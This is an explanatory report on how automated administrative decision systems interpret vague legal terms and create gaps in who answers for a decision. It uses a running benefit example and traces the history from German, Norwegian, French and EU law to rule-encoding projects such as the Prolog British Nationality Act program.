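# Responsibility gaps when automated systems interpret the law

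## What it means for a computer to interpret the law, and for an official to disown the result

Public authorities began using computers for administrative work in the 1950s, and software now decides many individual cases from start to finish. In Estonia, information systems calculate income tax refunds and grant child benefits with no official involved, according to *Estonia mulling automating late fees and other penalties*, a December 2025 report by the public broadcaster's ERR News. An automated decision is a decision about a person or firm that a computer makes (fully automated) or prepares for an official to approve (partly automated).

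Child benefit is an easy case because the system checks the child's age and place of residence, and few people disagree about what "age" means. Other laws depend on words that reasonable people read differently, so someone has to choose an interpretation before anyone can apply the law. When a computer handles such a law, the official may attribute the outcome to the machine, and the person affected may never find anyone who can defend the interpretation. This is a responsibility gap, a situation in which someone should be responsible for an outcome but nobody meets the conditions for it.

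### Two flatmates and one official

Suppose a country pays pensioners who live alone a supplement of 140 euros a month. The supplement ends when the claimant and another adult "live together as a household". Benefit rules like this are fairly common.

Marta, who is 67, receives the supplement. Her friend Piotr has rented her spare room for 22 months. They split the energy bill, keep separate bank accounts and buy their own food. Piotr drove her to hospital twice last winter.

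Lind, the official handling the case, has to work out what "household" means, because the statute doesn't define it. If it means a shared home, Marta loses the money. If it means shared finances, she probably keeps it. If it means something like a shared life, the answer depends largely on how much weight Lind gives the hospital trips. Lind considers why the supplement exists (a person living alone pays the whole rent), looks at what courts have held, and settles on shared finances. She concludes that one joint bill doesn't meet that test, so Marta keeps her 140 euros. Lind sends a letter with two paragraphs setting out the legal and factual grounds, which lawyers call a statement of reasons.

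To interpret a law is to settle what its text means for the case at hand when the words allow more than one reading, as Lind did when she chose the shared purse. "Household" is a vague legal term, a statutory expression with no exact boundary. *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (Pilving and Mikiver, 2020) gives "danger" and "overriding public interest" as examples from Estonian statutes. A kratt is a creature of Estonian folklore that does its master's bidding. Ivo Pilving chairs the administrative law chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court, and Monika Mikiver was an adviser at the justice ministry. They write that some of this vagueness comes with human language and that legislators leave some in on purpose, for flexibility.

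A provision that looks mechanical can still contain a vague term. Effer-Uhe, writing in German, uses the example of the section of the German Civil Code on intentional damage "against good morals". One can rewrite it as a conditional that suits a computer very well: if someone harms another (A), on purpose (B), and against good morals (C), then that person owes compensation. But someone must still make a value judgement to decide whether C is met, and Effer-Uhe argues that explicit programming cannot supply one.

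### Interpretation is one power, discretion another

Now suppose the office has overpaid Marta 600 euros, and the law provides that it "may waive repayment in whole or in part". Lind could waive everything, half or nothing, and each could be lawful. Discretion is this power, given to an official by law, to choose among several lawful outcomes. ERR News explains it similarly, as a choice between multiple possible outcomes, and uses late fees as an everyday example. Lind must still consider the purpose of the law and the relevant facts of the case.

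The difference matters most in court. A judge who thinks Lind misread "household" can correct her reading, but usually has to accept her decision to waive 200 euros even if the judge would have waived 300. Pilving and Mikiver describe a case in which the police use both powers on the same person, a foreign repeat offender whom they want to expel. Whether the offender is a danger is a question of interpretation that includes a forecast. The police estimate the probability of a new offence, then judge whether it reaches a threshold that the legislature never put into numbers. Courts can review this whole assessment, but their review of the consequences, such as how long to bar the person from the country, is limited.

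Software blurs this line a little. Estonia's justice ministry wants programs to make simple discretionary decisions using standard rules, based for instance on how late a payment was and whether the payer has been late before. The official who wrote such rules would have chosen the outcome for everyone in advance. If a person objects, an official takes over from the program. This is one form of human review, in which a person with the power to change an automated decision reconsiders it before or after it takes effect.

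### Three kinds of software, same flatmates

A rule-based system applies if-then rules that people have written. For Marta's supplement, an analyst might write that if two adults have shared a registered address for more than 12 months, they count as a household. Marta and Piotr have shared one for 22 months, so the payments stop. This is the shared-roof reading, and the analyst may have chosen it only because the population register records addresses but not who buys the food. Huggins (2021), an Australian study of automation and administrative law, lists features of automation that fit badly with legal rules made for human decision-makers, and the first is that code and law have different languages and logics.

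Machine learning works differently: the software derives its decision rule from past data, and no person writes the rule out. Pilving and Mikiver give the formula for the simplest version, a linear regression:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are facts about the case, the w's are weights, and ŷ is the output. In training, the program tries combinations of weights, sometimes millions of times, and keeps those whose outputs are closest to the past decisions. Suppose the office trains such a system on thousands of old household files and gets weights of 0.02 for each month at a shared address, 0.30 for a joint bank account, and 0.25 for a shared energy contract. Marta's score is 0.02 × 22 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.69. If the office has set the cut-off at 0.60, the system classifies her and Piotr as a household.

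Nobody at the office decided that 22 months at the same address should count for more than a joint account. The algorithm derived the weights from older files, including any mistakes Lind's colleagues made in them. People did choose the cut-off, the data and the type of algorithm, and these choices matter a great deal, because two algorithms that are both very precise overall can give opposite answers in the same case. With three weights, an official could at least see how the system reached its result. Larger systems are often so complex that even their creators cannot explain an individual result.

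A language model is a machine-learning system trained on text that can read and write legal language. Given the statute, the case law and Marta's file, it will return a letter with a paragraph on the purpose of the supplement, quite possibly a better one than Lind's. In 2020 Pilving and Mikiver called it naïve and dangerous to imagine that a kratt could soon hold a reasoned debate or comprehend legal texts. Models now write legal argument fluently, but people still dispute whether they understand it and whether the written argument has much to do with how the system reached the result.

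Lind may still have an "approve" button in any of these arrangements. That makes the decision partly automated and exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility in military teams of humans and machines, traces concern about this bias to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1966 of "magical thinking" about quite basic automated systems.

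### Who owns the decision, who pays, who explains

Take the rule-based version. The payments stop and Marta complains. "Who is responsible?" now has several answers, depending on what she wants.

Attribution is the legal rule that treats a decision as the act of a given authority, whoever or whatever produced it. This rule leaves no responsibility gap. A competent institution may use automatic devices, such as traffic lights, to exercise its powers, and in Pilving and Mikiver's view the decision always remains formally attributed to the institution, which stays legally responsible for it. So the benefit office cannot tell Marta that the software's decision was somebody else's.

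Liability means having to bear the legal consequences of a decision, such as compensation or discipline. If a court finds after eight months that the office misread the law, the office owes Marta 1,120 euros in arrears, perhaps with interest. The office can pay this without anyone understanding what went wrong.

Answerability, the duty to give reasons for a decision when others ask, is harder to come by. Marta asks why "household" covers a lodger with his own shelf in the fridge. Lind does not know, because she never chose the 12-month rule. The analyst who did has left, or works for a contractor. Pilving and Mikiver argue that a citizen need not accept the reply "I don't know why, but the machine made this decision about you", because the use of public authority, unlike private freedom, must always be justified. An authority may also have to explain why it interpreted a provision one way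 and not another. Pilving and Mikiver report that school authorities in Houston used an algorithmic process to end teachers' contracts in 2011. In the litigation that followed, the administrator could not explain how the algorithm worked and claimed to have no ownership or control of the technology.

Blame, finally, is the judgement that someone did wrong, and people can blame someone who cannot answer for the decision. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), rules that require a person to check an algorithm shift responsibility from agency leaders and software vendors to the operators. Lind pressed "approve", so she may be reprimanded for a reading of the law that she neither chose nor could explain.

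So an authority can be fully liable even though no one in it can justify the interpretation it applied. This affects more people than Marta, because if the office settles her claim without defending or revising the 12-month rule, the program will apply the rule to the next lodger too.

The University of Tartu's *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026) is a law faculty's opinion on an Estonian bill that would let agencies automate their decisions as they see fit, including those that involve vague legal terms or discretion. The faculty argues that an official's decision rests on human interpretation and can be tied to a particular person, whereas an automated decision can be tied only to a system's design and an abstract program, which weakens individual responsibility. This is compatible with Pilving and Mikiver's view of attribution, because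 the law attributes the decision to the office even though no individual there is answerable for the reasoning. The comparison somewhat overstates how much officials interpret, since a caseworker who pastes a standard paragraph from the office manual has not interpreted much. Still, Marta can ask that caseworker, or whoever wrote the manual, to explain the paragraph.

### Flight from responsibility in the face of the computer

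One can describe Lind's reply that the system decided as flight from responsibility in the face of the computer. The popular phrase "computer says no" describes something milder. In *Computer says no*, a paper on automated decisions in Australian government, Hogan-Doran explains the phrase as an attitude in customer service in which staff look up what the system holds and decide accordingly, apparently without common sense. The phrase is a complaint about unhelpfulness, whereas flight from responsibility is worse because the official also gives up the duty to justify the outcome.

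In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how people disown results by blaming the computer. She counted this among four barriers to accountability, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* lists as the problem of many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and software ownership without liability. As *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) retells her account, computers now carry out tasks that people in positions of responsibility used to do, so it is natural to blame the computer when something goes wrong. Once people have one explanation for an error, they also tend to underestimate the part other humans played. She likened blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because a computer can cause harm but is not a moral agent and cannot bear moral blame.

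An official can end up avoiding responsibility for a result without acting in bad faith. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) identifies three phenomena that open an accountability gap when people delegate decisions to software. Responsibility spreads over several parties, so it is hard to say who should answer for a decision. Outside pressure leads people to accept the system. And people accept its output because they don't know how it works. All three apply to Lind. A contractor maintains the program, her employer requires her to use it, and the screen shows her a result without a reason.

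When government software went wrong in Michigan, officials tended to blame the unknowable nature of the algorithms, according to a TIME article that the University of Michigan excerpts. The article describes the result with a term from legal scholars, an "accountability gap", in which neither the designer nor the state takes responsibility.

### The worry, step by step

Put as an argument, the worry runs as follows.

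1. Applying a law to a person requires interpretation. This is hardly in dispute for "household" or "danger". It is doubtful for plain rules, such as Estonia's land-tax statements, which follow set rules throughout.
2. Whoever interprets the law for a public authority should answer for the reading. As a demand on public power, this step is the least contested of the five.
3. The software interprets, but it cannot answer. Both claims are contested. Pilving and Mikiver deny that a machine performs any legal reasoning, and hold that the need to interpret moves to the stage at which people build the system or the system learns. Language models, which produce reasons on request, have reopened the question of whether software can answer.
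4. Officials point to the software. This is a claim about behaviour, and it may be true of one office and false of the next.
5. So nobody answers for the reading. This is contested too, and some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps of this kind exist at all.

Step 5 also needs a premise missing from the list, that nobody behind the official can answer either. The analyst, the contractor, the head of the agency and a minister all stand behind Lind. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) raises the same problem for software that does the work of courts, where it is unclear whether responsibility should fall on the researchers who designed the system, the engineers who implemented it, or the company that provides the service. All of them have much less contact with the outcomes of particular cases than a trial judge does, which makes them awkward candidates. The paper does not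 pick one, and suggests the choice will be inherently political.

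## The first computerised administrations and the first laws against abdication, 1959 to 1995

Within a few years of the first computers reaching public offices, West German lawyers were arguing over whose decision a computer's output was. *E-Government*, Guckelberger's paper for the association of German constitutional law professors, dates the first legal writing on the subject to the late 1950s. Authorities had started to use mainframes for bulk work such as taxation, and lawyers had to decide what the output was in law. By the mid-1960s they had a workable answer on attribution. They worried less about answerability, and the loudest complaints about it came from computer scientists, who accused decision-makers of abdicating to systems they did not understand. French legislators took up the complaint in the 1970s and European legislators in the 1990s. Their laws cover computers that draw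 up a profile of a person, but mostly not computers that apply a statute.

### Whose will does a printout express?

In German law, a decision by which an authority settles an individual case is a *Verwaltungsakt*, or administrative act. A tax assessment is one, and a notice ending Marta's supplement would be too. The classification matters because an administrative act becomes binding if the person does not challenge it in time. Traditional doctrine treated such an act as a declaration of will, which has to be somebody's will. When a machine calculates and prints a tax bill and no official looks at it before it is sent, it is hard to say whose will the bill declares.

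Karl Zeidler thought the difficulty was real. According to *Karl Zeidler (1923–1962)* (Hüther and Lepej, 2023), his short 1959 book on the mechanisation of administration grew out of the lecture with which he had just qualified as a professor at Heidelberg. Zeidler divided a machine-made decision into a legal component and a technical one. Guckelberger reports that he called the technical component a *Verwaltungsfabrikat*, roughly an "administrative manufactured article". The division places the will in the legal component, where a human being is involved, and treats the printed output as a factory product.

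When an official misreads a statute, a court can set the decision aside as unlawful. If an automated decision is treated as a manufactured article, a defect in it raises the question of who pays for the damage, perhaps without anyone being at fault. Lawyers did discuss automation in those terms, and strict liability under public law was among the problems they were then starting to see in it. Zeidler had little time to develop the idea before he died in September 1962, aged 39. Hüther and Lepej describe him as largely forgotten, though an important innovator on some subjects.

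Hans Peter Bull, who became West Germany's first federal data protection commissioner in 1978, rejected the division in a 1964 book on administration by machines. He argued that the machine's decision is a single thing and belongs to the authority, because the authority programmed the machine beforehand. For Bull, the will that Zeidler could not find in the printout is in the program. On this view, the notice that stops Marta's money under the 12-month rule for shared addresses is entirely the office's own decision, since the office adopted the rule before her case came up. A fault in the program is then the office's own mistake, repeated in every case the program handles.

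Luhmann (1966), in *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* ("Law and automation in public administration"), agreed with Bull about attribution but did not find the question very interesting. Niklas Luhmann, later one of Germany's best-known sociologists, was then a civil servant at a research institute in Speyer. The institute had been asked to investigate a suspicion that computers did not pay for themselves in government. According to the editor's preface, Luhmann soon moved on from that question, and from Zeidler's question of whether the law allows people to transfer decisions to a machine at all. He wanted to know how legal work and machine work should fit together and what should happen when the result is wrong. His chapters on errors in decisions, on how to handle those errors with the public, and on the responsibility of officials take up 41 of the book's 135 pages of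 text.

Luhmann argued that automation does not make administration simpler. A computer can only carry out steps that someone has made radically simple, and this requires a more complicated system. The difficulty moves from the daily decisions to the design, so someone has to settle the meaning of a term like "household" before the first claim arrives. Luhmann doubted that lawyers were ready for this. They were used to deciding problems one at a time, after they had arisen, and were cautious at the planning table because they had to imagine every possible future case as if it had already happened. They could also tell themselves that computers were a matter for the organisation department. The planners, meanwhile, worked in a hurry and planned ten years ahead with data that changed every year.

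Luhmann attributed every output to the authority, but he also warned fairly clearly about who would choose the readings of the law if the lawyers stayed away. By "lawyer" he meant anyone in the administration whose role involved applying the law, including the middle-ranking municipal staff who did much of that work, so Lind would count.

### The German answer of 1976

The West German legislature sided with Bull and Luhmann. When it codified administrative procedure in 1976, it referred to administrative acts issued "with the help of automatic devices", a phrase that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, trace to three provisions of the original Act. An act issued this way is still the authority's own administrative act, which leaves no room for Zeidler's view of it as a manufactured article.

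The same three provisions relaxed the procedure for authorities that used the devices. An authority could skip the hearing, at which a person gives her side before the decision, and could leave out the statement of reasons where the circumstances did not call for one. It could also send the notice without a signature or the name of any official. The Act that allowed these omissions also made the computer's decision fully the authority's own.

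In 1976 there was a decent practical case for exempting automated decisions from the duty to give reasons. Computers could print an amount but could not compose a paragraph, and typing reasons for a million tax bills would have wiped out the savings. That case has since weakened. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer read the exceptions narrowly to preserve procedural safeguards, and note that one leading commentary calls the exemption from giving reasons dead law. Scholars now argue for the opposite rule, that an automated decision needs reasons more than other decisions do, because the person affected cannot see how it was made.

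The constitution of the German state of Bremen has provided since 1947 that man ranks above technology and machines. But this principle gives little help to a court deciding whether a pension notice must include written reasons.

### Housing benefit in Norway, 1972

West German authorities automated routine procedures in finance, social administration and personnel during the 1960s, mostly as an aid to officials. Norway went further. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, reports that by 1972 the country was using "fully automated legal decision-making" to calculate benefits under its housing laws. He relies on the Norwegian legal scholar Dag Schartum, and mentions the system mainly to show that the wish to automate legal decisions is old. He gives no figures for errors or complaints, so the example shows that such a system could run but not how well it treated people.

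Housing benefit was a natural place to start, because schemes of this kind usually depend on the rent, the income and the number of people in the home, and most of that is arithmetic. Counting the people may require interpretation, though. Unless the legislature has said exactly who counts, somebody in Oslo has to decide whether to include lodgers when writing the program, as in the example of Piotr's spare room.

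### Computer scientists and the charge of abdication

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who had written about "magical thinking" in the 1960s, made the charge of abdication most plainly in 1972. He argued that many commonly used programs had grown so complex that even the people who wrote them could not understand them before the effects of using them became irreversible. Institutions depended on these systems too much to give them up, and nobody understood them well enough to change them. In his view, a policymaker who bases decisions on such a system has handed his responsibility to the machine, whatever his job title.

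Weizenbaum also explained how a program can work without anyone understanding it. Just as a military commander with no military or political theory can still give orders to his army, a program with no theory behind it can still produce complicated behaviour. His main example was the American habit of describing huge computer systems as responsible for keeping international peace. He asked who had given the systems that responsibility, and who people should complain to if they failed. He also thought that policymakers' distance from the people affected made those people easier to forget, since they appeared in the calculation only as parameters.

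This argument is strong for systems that nobody understands, but weaker for the rest. An official who relies on the 12-month rule could read it in a minute if someone showed it to her. Her problem is that nobody shows it to her, or that she has no power to change it, and either can happen with a simple program.

Abbe Mowshowitz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, gave the lecture *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (1977) at a symposium on philosophy and computer technology in New Paltz, New York. He used the phrase "abdication of responsibility" for the public's readiness to leave political questions to experts, a broader problem than trust in machines. During the Vietnam War, for example, Americans heard that foreign policy was too complicated for the average citizen to judge. He saw computers as the latest tool in a process that large organisations had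 learned from factories. They break a complex job into simple steps, replace the skilled worker with people and machines working together under managers, and finally remove the people. Craftsmen had already gone through this, and Mowshowitz thought it was now happening to middle managers.

Someone in the middle of such an organisation is left with a technical responsibility, for a report or a data field, and that too may end up in a program. Mowshowitz insisted that spreading out technical responsibility does not spread out moral responsibility. Power collects at the top, the tasks are scattered, and "responsibility is everywhere and nowhere". He added that judgement, like a motor skill, has to be practised, and that people who rarely get to use it may lose it.

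Welfare offices were one of Mowshowitz's two main examples, the other being health care. Welfare programmes are expensive and full of transactions, and computers are good at tracking them, so attempts at reform tend to turn into fraud control and standard reporting forms. He predicted, largely by analogy with factories, that caseworkers would become data-gathering police, with heavier caseloads and as little human contact as possible. He allowed for short-term gains, such as less paperwork and a better chance that clients would get the benefits they were entitled to. His best evidence was a 1967 study by Ida Hoos of a failed attempt to apply systems analysis to welfare in California. The analysts there knew little about welfare, and modelled the administration's need for information on what computers could do. Mowshowitz admitted that the effects on caseworkers could "only be surmised", and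 expected hard data to arrive too late to help.

Langford's reply to a later generation of critics applies here too. He argues that human officials are also a black box, with their own bias, custom, laziness and error, so it is sensible to compare their failures with those of computers. Mowshowitz could accept most of that, since he held that bureaucracy had been reducing officials' use of judgement long before the computer arrived. But if he is right, the laws of the next two decades did not address the main cause, because they restricted only computers.

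The best-known expression of the worry is a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay by the philosopher Trystan Goetze on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, opens with the slide. The only source the essay gives is a photograph that MIT's computer science laboratory posted on Twitter, and it does not identify the speaker or the audience. The slide is therefore poor evidence of IBM's policy in 1979. It also concerns managers, whereas an official who decides about a pension has a duty that most managers do not have, which is to justify the decision to the person it affects.

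### France, 1974 to 1978

The first law against abdication grew out of a French scandal over government files. Early in 1974 the press learned of SAFARI, a project to use a single identifier for each person across all public registers. After protests, the prime minister forbade departments to link any more files without his permission, and a decree of 8 November 1974 gave a commission six months to propose safeguards. Its report, Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), is usually known as the Tricot report, after the commission's general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot.

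The commission reported that it had looked for specific cases in which computing had harmed people's liberties and had found few. Private agencies did offer to warn employers about workers they considered suspect, but they still used manual files. The commission was worried about how fast computing was growing. The number of computers in French administrations had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974. The health insurance funds had ten million people in their automated files and expected to reach thirty million.

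The commission noted that people usually reacted to a legal problem by saying that computing had made it worse, or perhaps revealed it, but had not created it. The commission agreed that this was generally true but thought the attitude rather passive, because a theoretical question becomes a real difficulty once the means are incomparably faster and more powerful. This is a fair answer to the point that clerks applied bad rules before computers did. One section of the report covers the public's ability to dispute the "truths" that computers produce, and another covers the need to specify who is responsible for what.

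The Act that followed is dated 6 January 1978. Article 1 declares that computing must be at the service of every citizen. Article 2, in the text before the Sénat, the upper house, contains two rules:

- No court decision that involves an assessment of human conduct may be based on automated processing that gives a definition of the person's profile or personality.
- No administrative or private decision that involves such an assessment may have this kind of processing as its *only* basis.

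A judge, then, may not use a computer-made personality profile even as one ground among several, while an official may use it if there is something else in the file. Both rules depend on there being a profile, and the debates show why. In a Sénat paper of the same session, opponents of the government warned that someone relying on computing alone could get a stereotyped and false image of a person. They feared that the machine would misjudge someone's character, and were not thinking about how it might interpret the words of a statute.

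Article 3 went further, though people quote it less often. It gave everyone the right to know and contest both the information and the reasoning used in automated processing whose results were invoked against them, whether or not the processing involved a profile. Under it, Marta could have demanded to see the 12-month rule and argued that it misreads "household". No particular official would have been obliged to defend the rule, but she would have known what to attack, which Lind could not have told her.

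### The European directive, 1990 to 1995

The European Commission proposed a data protection directive for the whole Community in July 1990, and the drafting took five years. A Council working party met more than thirty times between February 1991 and February 1994 to go through the text, according to the list of documents kept by CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge. On 15 October 1992, after the European Parliament had given its opinion, the Commission issued an amended proposal, COM(92) 422. Its draft Article 16 dealt with automated decisions about individuals, and the attached explanation contains the clearest official statement from this period of the worry about abdication.

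The Commission expected the misuse of data processing in decision-making to become a major problem. In its view, the results of increasingly sophisticated software, including expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning), have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". Human decision-makers may give these results too much weight and so abdicate their own responsibilities. Psychologists later measured this tendency under the name automation bias. The rhetoric scholar Carolyn Miller, cited by Langford, had already argued in 1978 that technology encourages people to see its way of describing the world as truer and more transparent than others.

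The draft gave people the right to refuse a decision only if it met three conditions. It had to be adverse, meaning that someone could invoke it against the person with real consequences. Sending a sales brochure to people selected by computer did not count. The decision also had to come solely from automatic processing, and that processing had to apply a standard profile, good or bad, to the person's data. The Commission's example was an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on the result of a computerised psychological test.

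On the second condition the Commission was stricter than the word "solely" suggests. The draft prohibited users from strictly applying whatever the system produced, which seems to cover a person who is present but simply follows the screen. Data processing could help with a decision, but human judgement had to play a part, and a larger one when the danger to the individual was greater. This at least aims at the abdicating official whom the Commission had described. The Commission left others to work out how much of her own thinking Lind must do before the decision stops being the computer's.

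Some members of the European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission refused, arguing that consent offers little protection when the two sides are unequal, as with a job-seeker and an employer. It did make an exception for contracts. A bank could let a computer approve loans on its own, but if the score was negative, the bank had to protect the applicant, for instance by postponing the answer until it had done a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The draft also gave people a right to learn the reasoning behind an adverse automated decision.

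The Council accepted the approach of the amended proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Personal data protection*, a summary of the procedure. The member states also agreed to drop the formal distinction between public and private bodies, so that a benefit office and a bank came under the same rules. The European Union adopted the resulting *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) on 24 October 1995. Its Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects or significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by a law that also protected the person's legitimate interests. Another article entitled people to know the logic of the processing, at least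 for decisions of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the Directive in 2018, kept much of this design.

### The cash dispenser and the pension

In 1992 the Commission had also given an example of what its rule would not cover. If a cash dispenser does not pay out because a customer has exceeded his credit limit, he cannot complain under the rule, because no one has drawn up a personality profile. That seems right for cash dispensers, since the limit is a number in a contract and nobody needs to interpret it.

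The program that stops Marta's supplement works in much the same way. It compares 22 months with 12 and produces a result, without assessing her reliability or character. Article 2 of the French Act and Article 15 of the Directive would have treated it as harmless, like the cash dispenser, and probably also the Norwegian housing system and most of the tax software that had started the German debate. Unlike a credit limit, however, the 12-month threshold is somebody's interpretation of "live together as a household". Legislators worried about machines that judge people, and more or less assumed that a machine applying a rule does only what the law requires.

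A system that scores households from old files, like the one that gave Marta 0.69, is closer to what they had in mind. Whether two people live as a couple or as landlady and lodger is arguably a matter of conduct, and a court in 1996 could have ruled either way. Even if it had ruled against the office, the office could have asked the legislature to authorise the system by statute, with a complaints procedure attached. Or it could have had Lind click "approve" and argued that the decision was no longer solely automated.

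## Turning statutes into code: where the interpretation goes

The program that stops Marta's supplement after 12 months at a shared address contains somebody's reading of the word "household". Schartum (2016), in *Law and algorithms in the public domain*, describes how such readings get into programs in Norwegian government and calls the process "transformation". An agency collects the legal sources on a subject, works out acceptable rules from them, and writes the rules in a programming language. Usually a project team of agency staff and outside experts does the work. The team reads the law "once and for all", and the program applies that reading to everybody.

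### From the statute to the program

The team first chooses its sources. Besides the Act, there are usually regulations under it, court decisions about it, and circular letters in which the agency has told its staff how to apply it. If the team overlooks a judgment, the program will decide every case as if that judgment did not exist.

Then the team decides what each term means. Schartum uses the example of "retired person". A country may have several large pension schemes and many small ones, and one person can belong to two or more, so the team must decide which memberships make somebody retired. More than one answer is legally acceptable. But the agency wants the program to collect facts automatically, so the team tends to prefer a meaning that the program can apply using data from existing registers.

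Next, someone must decide whether a claimant has to meet all of the conditions or only one, and in what order the program should check them. Sometimes the statute omits a detail the program needs, such as the number of days in a "week". A benefit of 420 euros a week comes to 60 euros a day over a seven-day calendar week and 84 euros a day over a five-day working week. An official can ignore the question until someone claims for part of a week, but the program can't run without the number.

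Finally, the team decides what to leave out. A program performs logical and arithmetical operations, so it cannot exercise a power to choose among several outcomes. The team has to write a fixed rule instead or send those cases to an official. It also leaves out some provisions because they are inconvenient to code. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, gives an example from the food stamp programme, which helps poor households buy food. Unemployed adults without children could receive food stamps for only three months, but the rule had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and omit the exceptions.

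A form can also leave people out. In 2005, Florida's online application for public assistance made applicants choose their status from a menu that had no entry for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such applications. The online form was the only way to apply and caseworkers could not overrule it, so these relatives were shut out. Florida agreed to change the form after a legal challenge.

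Luhmann warned that lawyers at the planning table must imagine every future case. The project team has to do this, and it settles even questions that officials might never have faced before the Act's repeal. Schartum therefore thinks the work is more like legislating than applying a law.

### One rule, two programs

American food stamp law gives homeless people extra help, such as a deduction from their countable income. A person staying with someone else counts as homeless if the arrangement is temporary and lasts "not more than 90 days in the residence of another individual". Suppose Ruth lost her flat, slept 60 nights at her sister's, and has now slept 45 nights at a friend's. The statute's wording leaves unclear whether the 90-day limit applies to each home separately or to all of them together.

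In the code below, `stays` is the list of nights Ruth has spent with each host, with the present host last.

```python
stays = [60, 45]

# Version A: the limit applies to the present host only
homeless = stays[-1] <= 90

# Version B: the limit applies to all hosts together
homeless = sum(stays) <= 90
```

Version A compares 45 with 90, so Ruth counts as homeless and gets the deduction. Version B compares 105 with 90, so she doesn't count as homeless and gets no deduction.

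A lawyer could defend either version. The argument for A is that the statute mentions the home of one other person, and someone who moves from sofa to sofa is hardly more settled than someone who stays on the first one. The argument for B is that a limit that restarts with every move would never apply to people who move often enough, and Congress presumably meant it to apply to some people. Official guidance or a court might settle the point. Otherwise, a hearing officer would have to choose a version and could briefly explain why.

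Both versions run without errors, so a technical check would not reveal that anyone had made a legal choice. Someone may even make that choice outside the code. If the application form asks only when Ruth moved to her present address, the office has no data for version B, so whoever designed the form has made the choice.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) at Imperial College London, in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language built on logic. A Prolog program consists of rules of the form "A if B and C". To establish A, the computer tries to establish B and C, each of which may have conditions of its own. One such rule makes a child a citizen if the child was born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and a parent was a citizen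 or settled there.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. By December, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules. The program put questions to the user, who could ask why it needed a fact or how it had reached a conclusion.

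The Act contains vague phrases such as "having reasonable excuse" and "having sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues found these only at the lowest level of detail, beneath more concrete questions about dates and places. They chose the simplest approach, which was to assume that a vague condition holds and attach it to the answer. The program could conclude that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character", and someone else would have to judge his character. They treated discretion in much the same way. The Act lets the Secretary of State extend a 12-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so they wrote one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State so decides. What they left untranslated was mostly amendments to other Acts, criminal offences and further decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion.

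This design keeps the interpretation of vague terms with a person. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, a 2022 assessment by a research project on computational law, objects that a user's idea of good character may differ from what the courts have held. That is true, but the user at least knows that she answered the question. A benefit system that processes a hundred thousand payments overnight can't use the same method, because nobody is there to answer and the office must still decide whether to pay.

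Provisions without vague terms also needed interpreting. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. A straightforward translation would therefore take missing information about the parents as proof that neither qualified and deny the child citizenship, the opposite of what the Act intends. The group rewrote the rule so that the program looks for contrary evidence only once both parents are known. They also had to decide when the child becomes a citizen, and chose the day of discovery because the birthday may be unknown.

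They met fewer ambiguities than they had expected and usually identified the intended meaning easily. But they had picked an easy Act, fairly self-contained and so new that it had no case law, and they tried the program on only a few people, real and imaginary. They also said they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that a programmer can encode the structure of a statute, but little evidence about how to encode the words that people go to court over.

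### From caseworkers to system designers

While Imperial College was experimenting, ordinary administrative systems were changing too. Bing (1990), in *Three Generations of Computerized Systems for Public Administration*, drew on some 15 years of Norwegian research to sort them into three generations:

- The first used databases and computers for calculation, and came with "computer-oriented legislation", statutes written to suit the machine.
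- The second put the paper forms that structured casework onto screens.
- The third, which was only emerging in 1990, would be a single workstation that also used knowledge-based methods, the family to which the Imperial College program belongs.

Bing was most concerned about how strict criteria replace vague ones in decisions and how offices reuse facts that they or others have already collected. These pressures lead a team to define a household by the address register.

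In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described the same development as a shift of power. Political scientists had long studied "street-level" bureaucrats, such as caseworkers and police officers, who deal with the public and have considerable freedom in how they apply the rules. Bovens and Zouridis call this freedom discretion, and include in it much of what this report calls interpretation. They argued that computers first turned many of these officials into screen-level bureaucrats, who enter data and follow the steps the software sets out. In the final stage, the system-level bureaucracy, the software handles the cases and discretion passes to its designers, who need never meet a claimant. Their Dutch examples were student grants and traffic fines.

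### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

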